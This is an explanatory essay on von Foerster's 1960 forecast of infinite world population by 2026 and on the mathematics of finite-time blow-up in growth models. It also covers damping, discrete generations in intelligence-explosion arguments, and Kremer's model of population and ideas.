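# Why models of accelerating growth predict their own breakdown, and what could slow the growth

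## Accelerating growth and the 1960 forecast of infinite population

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an equation to estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. They calculated that the population would become infinite on the date in the title if it kept growing in the same way. That date has now passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

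Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Their paper is probably the best-known example of a growth model that implies its own failure. No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation that reaches infinity at a finite date must stop being accurate before then. Researchers have since applied equations of the same family to economic output and to technology, including artificial intelligence. In these cases too, something must make growth depart from the curve, but the equation doesn't show what that will be or when it will happen.

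### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The growth rate of a quantity, written g, is its change per unit of time divided by its size. A town of 10,000 people that gains 200 in a year has a growth rate of 2 percent a year. The main patterns of growth are easy to tell apart by their doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If N is the population, then dN/dt = gN with g fixed, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g. At 2 percent a year, a population doubles in about 35 years, whether it starts with 10,000 people or ten million. Exponential growth has no upper limit, but the population is finite at every date.

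In logistic growth, the growth rate falls linearly as the population N rises: g = g₀ − g₁N. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, and growth stops when N reaches g₀/g₁. Ecologists call this ceiling the carrying capacity, the largest population that an environment and a technology can sustain. A population that has passed half the ceiling never doubles again. Plotted against time, the population follows a stretched S.

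Hyperbolic growth goes the other way, with g rising as a power of the size already reached. Doublings get quicker. In the simplest case, where g is proportional to N, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so that if one takes 50 years the next takes 25, the next 12.5, and an endless series of doublings fits inside a single century. The date on which that century ends is the critical date, written t*. (Super-exponential growth is the wider term. It covers any growth whose rate keeps rising, including cases that never reach infinity at a finite date.)

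### Why people might multiply faster as they become more numerous

Von Foerster and colleagues first considered a population with unlimited food, no hazards, and no individuals harming one another. Its growth rate depends only on how many offspring each individual has and how long it lives. Because both are fixed, the population grows exponentially.

In real environments, crowding increases competition for food and helps predators. A larger population also makes it easier to find a mate, but "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argues that competition more than cancels this advantage. Biologists therefore usually assume that the growth rate falls as the population rises. The simplest version of this assumption gives the logistic curve, and the paper accepts that it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

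They departed from this by drawing on game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction. Animals that communicate poorly are in a many-player game where one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Animals that communicate well can form coalitions. If the coalitions grow large enough, the whole population acts as one player, with nature as its only opponent. A bigger coalition is then more capable, so added members can reduce the hazards everyone faces and even raise living conditions above their natural level. They cited, in one sentence, the long build-up of social organisation, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication as evidence that humans are such a species. They presented this as a plausibility argument, and the paper relies mainly on what follows it.

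They supposed, tentatively, that the growth rate rises as a power of the population:

g = a₀ N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants for the data to settle. Putting this into dN/dt = gN gives

dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k).

Move all the N terms to one side, integrate, and let t* absorb the constant of integration. The result is k N^(−1/k) = a₀ (t* − t), and solving for N gives

N = K / (t* − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

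As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The growth rate is g = k / (t* − t), so it depends only on k and the time left until t*. In the general equation for growth with feedback, dx/dt = a x^p, the feedback exponent p is 1 + 1/k in this case.

### The fit to two thousand years of estimates

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, spread over roughly a hundred generations from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They threw out figures that seemed merely to repeat one another, and they used world totals because migration and local disasters disturb regional ones. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave:

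- t* = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The root mean square deviation, a typical distance between an estimate and the curve, was about 7 percent.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" introduced the growth rate as a "weak function" of population, but the fitted value of k is near 1, which makes the growth rate almost proportional to population. Twice as many people means about twice the growth rate, and the feedback exponent is about 2.

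If τ years remain until t*, the population will have doubled when τ × 2^(−1/k) years remain, so the doubling time is τ × (1 − 2^(−1/k)) years. With k = 0.990 the factor in brackets is 0.503, which makes the doubling time about half the time remaining. The paper prints this factor as 0.445, which would need a k of about 1.18 and is presumably a slip. With the correct factor, the formula gives a doubling time of 34 years in 1960, five and a half years in 2016 and about five months at the end of 2025. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives similar round numbers of 30 years, five years and half a year.

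Von Foerster and colleagues also asked how early someone could have predicted the date. They claimed that, using the same equation and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They didn't show their calculations, but the claim matters to their case because estimates that converge as data accumulate look more like a regularity than an accident. The equation works less well when extended into the distant past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first single human some 200 billion years ago, far beyond any estimate of the age of the universe. The researchers reported these results themselves and remarked that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back.

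The error margin of 5.5 years measures how precisely the data determine the date if this equation is accepted. It does not include uncertainty about the choice of equation. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers change the constants, and a critical date near 2100 with k = 1.17 also matches the data reasonably well. This match was judged by eye, not tested statistically, but it suggests that the data constrain the date less tightly than the printed margin implies.

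The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke. The forecast had a margin of five and a half years on either side, so the exact day could hardly have been meant seriously.

### The formula against the actual population

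The formula gives 2.7 billion people for 1958, the end of the period the authors studied. The table compares the formula's values for later years with the actual population. The population figure for 1990 is the United Nations estimate reported in Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992). The other population figures come from Gibbs, Moffett (1994), Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) and the milestones in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

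| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Source of actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 | Gibbs |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Popular Science |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | Popular Science |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | Cohen |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | Moffett |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 | Discover |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 | Popular Science |

For three decades the formula's figures were too low. The real population exceeded them by as much as an eighth, in 1974, and was still higher in 1990. The two matched around 1994, and after that the formula's figures were too high. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, whereas Moffett had expected about six billion by the turn of the century. It gives 26.6 billion for 2020, but the real population didn't pass eight billion until 2022.

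Commentators usually date the formula's failure to when the population fell below the predicted curve. The historian Alan MacEachern, whose account appears in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts this at about 1993. But the population's growth rate had fallen below the curve's well before 1987. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2 percent a year, faster than the curve's 1.7 percent. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by about 1.7 percent a year, while the curve rose by 2.2 percent. The earlier, faster growth kept the total above the curve for years, which hid the slowdown. The formula looked most accurate in the early 1990s only because the accelerating curve was then overtaking a population whose growth was slowing. Checking a model of accelerating growth only against totals therefore reveals its failure late.

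This reading fits Cohen's comment to Popular Science that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that nobody knew it then.

### Protest, replies and later checks

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. Mathematicians and demographers objected strongly, and SciTechDaily quotes the verdicts "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The published replies to the letters conceded nothing on the mathematics or the conclusions. They appeared under all three authors' names, but in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern found from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster wrote them alone. He mistook one letter, written as a joke, for an attack and sent in a withering rebuttal, which he had to rewrite in a hurry when the journal told him it was a joke.

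In 1962 the three authors published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* among the documents of the debate. Demographers commonly use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim that the assumptions will hold. By that standard the 1960 result is a projection, because in the paper's subtitle the population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two millennia.

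Demographers had a substantive reason for their scorn. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that specialists already knew the population was growing because more children were surviving, not because families were having more children. Death rates can fall only so far, so growth from that source has to end. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, added in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that human fertility has biological limits. The growth rates required by the formula support his point. They reach about 9 percent a year by 2016, 14 percent by 2020, and more than 100 percent in the last months before the predicted date.

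For about twenty years the formula predicted population better than its specialist critics did, although they understood the mechanism better. James Serrin returned to it in *Science* in 1975 with "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?", and Stuart Umpleby did so in 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table supports Umpleby's title, since the real population in 1987 was some 7 percent above the curve. In October 2026 *Science* published "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall of the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he writes that conventional projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s and that the hyperbola was consistently more accurate.

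Birchenall accepts von Foerster's mathematics but objects that he took the demographic conditions of one period for a permanent law. He argues that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000. He closes with a mock forecast that if the whole world shrank at Japan's present 0.77 percent a year, no one would be left on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would still leave nearly two million people on that date, but this doesn't undermine his point.) Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that he extends the warning to artificial intelligence, where present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

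Ediev thinks the model matches the data remarkably well from about 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. He thinks the match may reflect a real feedback in which more people produce more knowledge, which lets more people survive. In his view, the model may describe a true mechanism, and the forecast may have been wrong only about how long that mechanism could last.

### How seriously the authors meant it

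Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect an infinite population. TIME (1960) reported within weeks that von Foerster "does not really believe" in that outcome and was using the equation to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat that would keep the population steady by controlling births, which would make little sense if the catastrophe were unavoidable. MacEachern points out that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician. In the drafts humanity was going to "choke" to death, but in the printed version people are "squeezed to death", which is easier to picture and funnier.

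Von Foerster defended the formula in print for two years without stepping out of character, then never wrote about human population again. Many readers took him at his word. Science News ran the prediction as a headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), and textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation, mostly at face value, into the 1980s. SciTechDaily mentions two odder uses. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary, and in 1971 the equation appeared in an abortion case before the United States Supreme Court.

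Luis Rocha, a researcher whose early career von Foerster supported, discussed the paper with him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) faults Birchenall for overlooking the irony. He says von Foerster wanted to press people to act on population growth and to show how hopeless it is to apply an unchanging model to a system that adapts. The 1960 paper plainly supports the first aim. The evidence for the second is mainly Rocha's recollection and what is known of von Foerster's other work. The 1960 paper expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with human numbers for at least three more generations, solely because it had done so for the previous hundred.

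## Which equations reach infinity in finite time, and what stops them

Von Foerster's equation, with its feedback exponent of about 2, is one case of the general equation for growth with feedback:

dx/dt = a x^p

The growth rate of x is g = a x^(p−1), with a positive. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, x keeps growing forever, but its growth rate falls as it rises (p = 1/2 gives a quadratic curve, p = 0 a straight line). If p is above 1, x reaches infinity in finite time.

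### How far off the critical date is

The easiest way to find the date is to follow the growth rate instead of the quantity. If x rises by 1 percent, x^(p−1) rises by about (p−1) percent. The growth rate therefore grows at (p−1) times g:

dg/dt = (p−1) g²

Integrating from a starting growth rate g₀ gives 1/g = 1/g₀ − (p−1)t, which is the same as

g = g₀ / (1 − (p−1) g₀ t).

The denominator shrinks to zero, and g becomes infinite, at

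t* = 1 / ((p−1) g₀).

The constant a has dropped out, so the wait depends only on p and the current growth rate. The quantity follows x = x₀ (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)). The table applies these formulas to a quantity growing at 3 percent a year today.

| p | Years until t* | Size after 30 years (today = 1) | Size when the growth rate reaches 6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 2.46 | never reaches it |
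| 1.01 | 3,333 | 2.47 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1.1 | 333 | 2.57 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 33 | 10 | 2 |

Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that the solution reaches infinity in finite time if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the population. That is correct, but a small power may not matter in practice. If the growth rate rises with the 0.01 power of the population (p = 1.01), it takes 1,667 years to go from 3 to 6 percent, and by then the population has multiplied by about 10³⁰. Some limit would surely stop the growth before anyone noticed the acceleration.

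An exponent p slightly above 1 is also hard to detect. After 30 years, growth with p = 1.1 is only about 4 percent ahead of exponential growth. Von Foerster's population estimates typically differed from his curve by 7 percent. With data of that quality, a 30-year record couldn't distinguish growth that reaches infinity in 333 years from exponential growth, which never reaches it.

The formula for 1/g offers a better check than the totals. Under any power law with p above 1, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line with a slope of size p−1 and reaches zero at t*. Suppose something grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. The reciprocals are 10, 5 and 3.3, so the fall is already slowing. Ord (2026) uses these same growth rates as a warning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If they keep rising by ten points a month,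 the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but finite at every date.

### The blow-up integral

Feedback need not follow a power law. For the general equation dx/dt = f(x), with f positive everywhere above the starting size, there is a simple way to find out whether the solution blows up. At size x the quantity climbs at speed f(x), so a small further rise dx takes a time dx/f(x). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

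t* = ∫ dx / f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞.

If the total is finite, the solution reaches infinity at that date; otherwise it stays finite at every date. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states that a finite total is necessary and sufficient for the solution to reach infinity, provided that f has no infinitely steep changes. Mathematicians call this Osgood's test. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) extends it to equations with random noise and applies it to the spread of cracks in rigid surfaces. For f = a x^p the integral is x₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), which equals the 1/((p−1)g₀) found above.

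The test can be used without knowing f exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies it to bounds on the growth rate. If capability always grows at least as fast as a x^p with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than time x₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)). If it never grows faster than a x^p, with p at most 1 and a bounded, it cannot reach infinity in finite time.

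The integral also shows that accelerating growth and blow-up are different things. Take

dx/dt = k x log x.

If dx/dt = k x log x, the growth rate is k log x, which rises without limit as x grows, so growth is super-exponential. Substituting u = log x gives du/dt = k u, so u grows exponentially. The quantity x therefore grows as the exponential of an exponential, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. The growth rate is proportional to u, so it has a fixed doubling time. For example, if x is 1,000 today and growing at 3 percent a year, the growth rate doubles every 160 years, reaching 6 percent when x is a million and 12 percent when x is a trillion.

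With slightly stronger feedback, dx/dt = k x (log x)², x does reach infinity in finite time. The same substitution, u = log x, gives du/dt = k u², so the logarithm of x follows a hyperbola. Ord lists a series of borderline cases, such as x log x log(log x), which do not reach infinity in finite time but would if the last factor were raised to any power above 1.

Such cases deserve attention only if something real behaves like x log x. Ord thinks this is plausible when x and log x have separate causes. Suppose x is the number of AI researchers, and weak spillovers of ideas between them make each one's contribution proportional to log x. Their combined effect is then x log x. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had also favoured this form, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But Ord regards this as a narrow zone, because duplicated work or running out of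 easy ideas could easily push a process out of it.

Whether the integral converges depends on f at all sizes up to infinity, so strong feedback over one range can offset weak feedback over another. Measurements over a limited range therefore cannot settle whether a process would blow up, unless one assumes a particular form for f. Measuring p = 1.3 over a decade gives evidence of acceleration over that decade, but the date given by the formula for t* assumes that p stays at 1.3.

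Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, assume a different form, dy/dt = (y/τ) exp(Ky), where y is population relative to its starting level and τ is a time constant. With K above zero, y reaches infinity in finite time. For the period that begins in 1929, they fitted K = 0.072 and τ = 58.6 years. With these values, the integral for the time to blow-up is about 124 years, which matches their date of 2053, although they say that regime ended around 1970. With K below zero, the integral is infinite, so there is no blow-up. There is also no ceiling, because growth slows but never stops. The familiar logistic ceiling appears only when one replaces the exponential with a straight-line approximation.

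A solution can also break down at a finite time while the quantity itself stays finite. In du/dt = 1/(1−u), if u starts just above zero, it approaches 1 after about half a unit of time, and its slope becomes infinite there. Mathematicians call this quenching. Johansen and Sornette give a population example in which the growth rate becomes infinite but the population stays finite.

### Quantities that blow up only together

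Most explanations of accelerating growth involve at least two things that feed each other. Johansen and Sornette analyse a standard economic model with a fixed labour force, in which A is technology and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. New technology comes from existing technology and from the capital that researchers use. New capital comes from saving a fixed share of output. Ignoring wear and tear, they have

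dA/dt = b A^θ K^β
dK/dt = a A^(1−α) K^α

with α between 0 and 1. If capital stood still, technology could blow up only with θ above 1. If technology stood still, capital could not blow up at all, because α is below 1.

To see what the pair can do, suppose that both reach infinity at the same date, with A proportional to (t*−t)^(−δ) and K proportional to (t*−t)^(−κ). Putting these into the equations and matching the powers of (t*−t) on each side gives

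δ + 1 = θδ + βκ
κ + 1 = (1−α)δ + ακ

and hence

δ = (1 + β − α) / ((1−α)(θ + β − 1))
κ = (2 − θ − α) / ((1−α)(θ + β − 1)).

Capital and technology reach infinity together only if both exponents are positive. Johansen and Sornette give the condition as θ + β > 1. The formula for κ also requires θ < 2 − α. If θ is larger than that, technology reaches infinity on its own, so abruptly that capital is still finite when it happens.

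With θ = 0.6, β = 0.8 and α = 1/3, technology grows only as about the 2.5th power of time if capital is fixed, and capital grows as about the 1.5th power if technology is fixed. Both are slower than exponential. But when both can grow, θ + β = 1.4 exceeds 1, and the formulas give δ = 5.5 and κ = 4. Near the critical date, each halving of the time left multiplies technology by about 45 and capital by 16.

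The threshold makes sense once one looks at the capital equation, where the exponents on A and K sum to 1. If technology doubles, capital can eventually double too. Replace K by A in the technology equation, and its right-hand side becomes proportional to A^(θ+β), which blows up when the sum exceeds 1. (Capital in fact lags somewhat behind technology as t* approaches, but this doesn't move the threshold.)

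Blow-up is easier when population also grows. If population rises in step with output, as in Michael Kremer's model of population and ideas, its growth rate is proportional to A^(1−α). With technology fixed, population would grow exponentially. If population has any positive effect on research, both population and technology reach infinity in finite time, as long as θ stays below 2 − α. Johansen and Sornette noted that technology then diverges as (t*−t)^(−1/(1−α)) whatever the values of the other exponents.

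Longer loops follow a similar rule. Economists describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses elasticities to state when progress in AI algorithms would sustain its own acceleration. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities, better capabilities add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The product of these three elasticities, plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on further progress, must exceed 1. If each elasticity were 0.9, the product would be 0.73, and the direct effect would have to exceed 0.27. If one elasticity were near zero, raising the other two would hardly increase the product.

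Separate organisations can form such a loop too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives each research actor a reproduction number, which compares the further progress that a small gain makes possible with the added difficulty of making it. Small gains compound when this number is above 1, though that alone does not imply blow-up. If two laboratories each had 0.7 from their own work and 0.4 from borrowing the other's, neither would compound its gains alone, but together they would, because their combined number is 1.1.

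### What a damping term has to do

A damping mechanism keeps a quantity finite where feedback alone would drive it to infinity. Many things that slow growth do not manage this. Take the case p = 2 and subtract a loss proportional to size, such as a constant death rate or the wear on machinery:

dx/dt = a x² − c x

Below x = c/a the losses win and x dwindles to nothing. Above it the feedback wins, and its lead widens as x grows, because x² outgrows x. The blow-up integral gives

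t* = (1/c) ln( a x₀ / (a x₀ − c) ).

If feedback at first adds 5 percent a year and losses take away 2 percent, the solution blows up after about 25 years, compared with 20 years without losses. If losses take away 4.9 percent, so that x at first grows by only 0.1 percent a year, it still blows up after 80 years. Losses of this kind create a threshold for x, above which they delay the singularity but don't prevent it.

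More elaborate models show the same pattern. Jafari and colleagues model capital with increasing returns and steady depreciation, and find a singularity only above a critical level. In *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, Ichida (2026) adds a self-inhibiting term to an equation that blows up, and finds a boundary between starting points that lead to blow-up and those that do not.

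A loss that rises faster than the feedback has a different effect:

dx/dt = a x² − b x³

The growth rate is now ax − bx². It rises until x is half of a/b, then falls, and growth stops at a/b. This is hard to see early on, because when x is at 1 percent of its final level, the damping lowers the growth rate by only 1 percent of its value. Ord points out more generally that a term that starts out negligible can come to dominate later, just as exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve.

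What matters, then, is which term has the higher power. An instructive case is a carrying capacity that itself rises with population, because more people develop more tools and open up more land. Johansen and Sornette start from a logistic equation of this type. Write the capacity as m x^q, so that

dx/dt = r x (m x^q − x) = r m x^(1+q) − r x².

If the carrying capacity is proportional to the population raised to a power q greater than 1, it exceeds the population once the population is large enough, and the solution reaches infinity in finite time. When q is below 1, crowding eventually stops growth. To take invented numbers, if the capacity were 100,000 times the square root of the population, it would rise as long as the population grew, but growth would still stop at ten billion people.

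Damping can also weaken the feedback instead of subtracting from it. If ideas become harder to find as x rises, a falls too, say as x^(−s), and the feedback exponent drops from 2 to 2 − s. Growth still reaches infinity in finite time unless s is at least 1. With s = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5, and a process now growing at 3 percent a year reaches infinity in 67 years instead of 33.

If the feedback instead weakens over time because of some outside change in behaviour or policy, whether x still reaches infinity depends on how fast the feedback weakens. With p = 2 and a starting growth rate of 3 percent, a steady decline in the feedback of 4 percent a year is enough to make x level off at four times its starting size. A steady decline of 2 percent a year only delays the critical date from year 33 to year 55. Jafari and colleagues apply a related test to deliberate controls on AI. In their analysis,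 such controls rule out a singularity if they make the blow-up integral infinite.

Some limits restrict the speed of growth but not the size of the quantity. A cap on the yearly increase turns the curve into a straight line, and a cap on the percentage growth rate turns it into an exponential. Either cap removes the singularity, but the quantity keeps rising indefinitely. Growth stops only if f(x) falls to zero at a finite size.

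Damping that arrives late may fail even when it is strong. Győri, Nakata and Röst (2017), in *Unbounded and blow-up solutions for a delay logistic equation with positive feedback*, studied

dx/dt = r x(t) (1 + αx(t) − x(t−1)),

where the population's current size speeds up growth and its size one time unit earlier slows growth down. They proved that some solutions blow up whenever α is positive, however small. With r = 1 and α = 0.1, the delayed damping has ten times the weight of the instantaneous feedback, and small disturbances die away around a steady level of 1.11. But suppose x has been close to 1 for a while and then surges to 25. For the next half unit of time the damping still reflects the old level, and the equation reduces to dx/dt = 0.1x². The solution reaches infinity after 0.4 units, before the damping has registered the surge. A stable equilibrium is therefore no guarantee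 against a large enough shock.

### Feedback that works in discrete steps

In most of these equations, any rise in x immediately speeds up its further growth. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that much of the singular behaviour comes from this assumption of instant feedback. He is writing about the intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems improve AI systems. When an AI system helps design its successor, the design has to be finished, and engineers have to train and install the successor, before the next round can begin. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

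Suppose first that every generation takes one year and adds the square of the level already reached. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same feedback, dx/dt = x², reaches infinity after one year. The stepwise version never does, because there are only finitely many steps before any date and each adds a finite amount. This remains true with stronger feedback.

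Now let the generation times vary. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for their lengths, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the gains in capability. Ord's theorem states that capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so capability is finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes that total. If the generation times have a finite sum but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish before a finite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

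A singularity requires both that the generation times have a finite sum and that the gains add up without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the generation times add up to about 100.6 years. Capability then reaches infinity at the end of that time, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it, because those gains have no finite sum.

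Shrinking doubling times are therefore a poor guide to whether growth will reach infinity in finite time. In the sequence 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, the average doubling time falls from 67 days in one year to 34 days in the next, and it would keep falling towards zero. But each generation still takes one year, so there is no singularity.

### Solomonoff's example and a minimum generation time

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a process in 1985 that does meet both conditions. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law. Ord presents the argument as follows. Suppose that AI systems come to do all the research that keeps these doublings going. When computers become twice as fast, the digital researchers also work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after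 that half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time speed has doubled infinitely often. A smooth curve through these points is the p = 2 hyperbola with a starting growth rate of 25 percent a year, and the formula for t* gives the same four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later noticed that the speed-ups don't have to be exponential for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, and the total is about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

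Manufacturing chips and running experiments still take time. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five proceed as before, since the fifth takes an eighth of a year. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks, so it and every later doubling take a month.

| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | No minimum | Minimum of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
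| 5 | 32 | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1.4 days before year 4 ends | 4.3 years |
| 20 | about a million | 2 minutes before year 4 ends | 5.1 years |
| 30 | about a billion | 0.1 seconds before year 4 ends | 6.0 years |

With a minimum generation time, speed no longer becomes infinite at year 4. It settles into exponential growth, doubling every month and so multiplying by about 4,000 every year. For people living with the machines, the difference between the two columns would be little comfort. If each generation added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, a minimum generation time would make growth linear.

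Burtsev derives a similar limit from a continuous model with a fixed delay. As research speeds up, the rate at which small gains amplify cannot exceed ln R / τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the length of the development cycle, so a gain multiplies by at most R per cycle. With R = 1.5 and two cycles a year, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. More researchers or computers can't raise it unless they shorten the cycle or raise R.

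### What the discrete model leaves out

Ord's theorem describes a single loop in which all feedback waits for the end of a generation. The same holds for a continuous equation in which growth depends only on the level a fixed time earlier. Over any stretch shorter than the delay, the past level is already known and finite, so growth is finite too, and the argument repeats for the next stretch. But these results need a minimum lag, and an average lag is not enough. Ichida studied feedback that draws on all past values, with recent values counting most:

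du/dt = ( ∫ α e^(−β(t−s)) u(s) ds )^p, with the integral running over the whole past.

The memory acts as a second growing quantity, v, so the equation becomes the coupled pair du/dt = v^p and dv/dt = αu − βv. Solutions that start from a positive history blow up for every p above 1, however long the average lag 1/β is. This happens because some of the feedback is always nearly instantaneous, and that part dominates near the singularity.

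Delay can even create a singularity. *Delay-induced blow-up in a planar oscillation model* (2018) reports that a simple oscillating system that does not blow up on its own can do so when a constant delay is added. This does not contradict Ord, whose fixed delay applies to all of the feedback. The delayed logistic equation of Győri and colleagues also has a fixed delay, but only on the damping, and it blows up through the undelayed feedback.

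AI development looks like a mixture of loops of different lengths rather than one loop with a fixed length. According to Ord, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. Mathematically, the fast loops could still allow a singularity. Ord argues that each fast loop affects only a small part of what makes AI research productive, and would soon run out of improvements if the slower parts didn't change. This is a judgement about engineering that doesn't follow from the theorem. It seems reasonable for software around an unchanged model, but less obvious for a future system that could quickly change its own internal workings.

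The theorem also concerns infinite sums, but no real process completes infinitely many generations. Ord accepts that the division between singular and non-singular growth may lose its meaning once a ceiling or a minimum generation time applies. For example, ten observed generations, each half as long as the one before, fit both Solomonoff's sequence and one that reaches a minimum generation time at the eleventh.

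Finally, the generation times and gains are inputs to the theorem, which doesn't model what produces them. In Solomonoff's example, the speed of the digital researchers alone determines how long a doubling takes. But keeping Moore's law going took more and more researchers and capital, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however fast its designers think.

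## Whether past growth really followed such a curve

A hyperbola's critical date matters only if growth has followed the hyperbola until now. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population without an economic theory to explain it. Later researchers added a theory, extended the record back a million years and turned from population to economic output. Their critics argue that a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with jumps between them, fit the same record, and that much of the record is guesswork.

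### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Inventing a technology costs the same however many people use it. If everyone is equally inventive, a larger population therefore gains more from invention than a smaller one. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this idea with Thomas Malthus's assumption that available technology limits the size of the population.

Let output Y depend on technology A and population L, with the amount of land fixed:

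Y = A L^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Each extra person adds less output than the one before, so income per head, A L^(α−1), falls as the population grows. The population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below, which keeps income near that level. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the population by 3 percent and leaves income per head unchanged.

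Now suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Technology then grows at the rate cL, where c is inventiveness per head. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

dL/dt = (c / (1−α)) L².

This is a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 2, close to the value von Foerster had found. Under the weaker assumption that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and with α again 2/3, the exponent drops to 5/3, but the equation still reaches infinity in a finite time. Kremer did not expect the equation to hold forever. In his fuller model, technology eventually grows faster than population, incomes rise, and richer people have fewer children.

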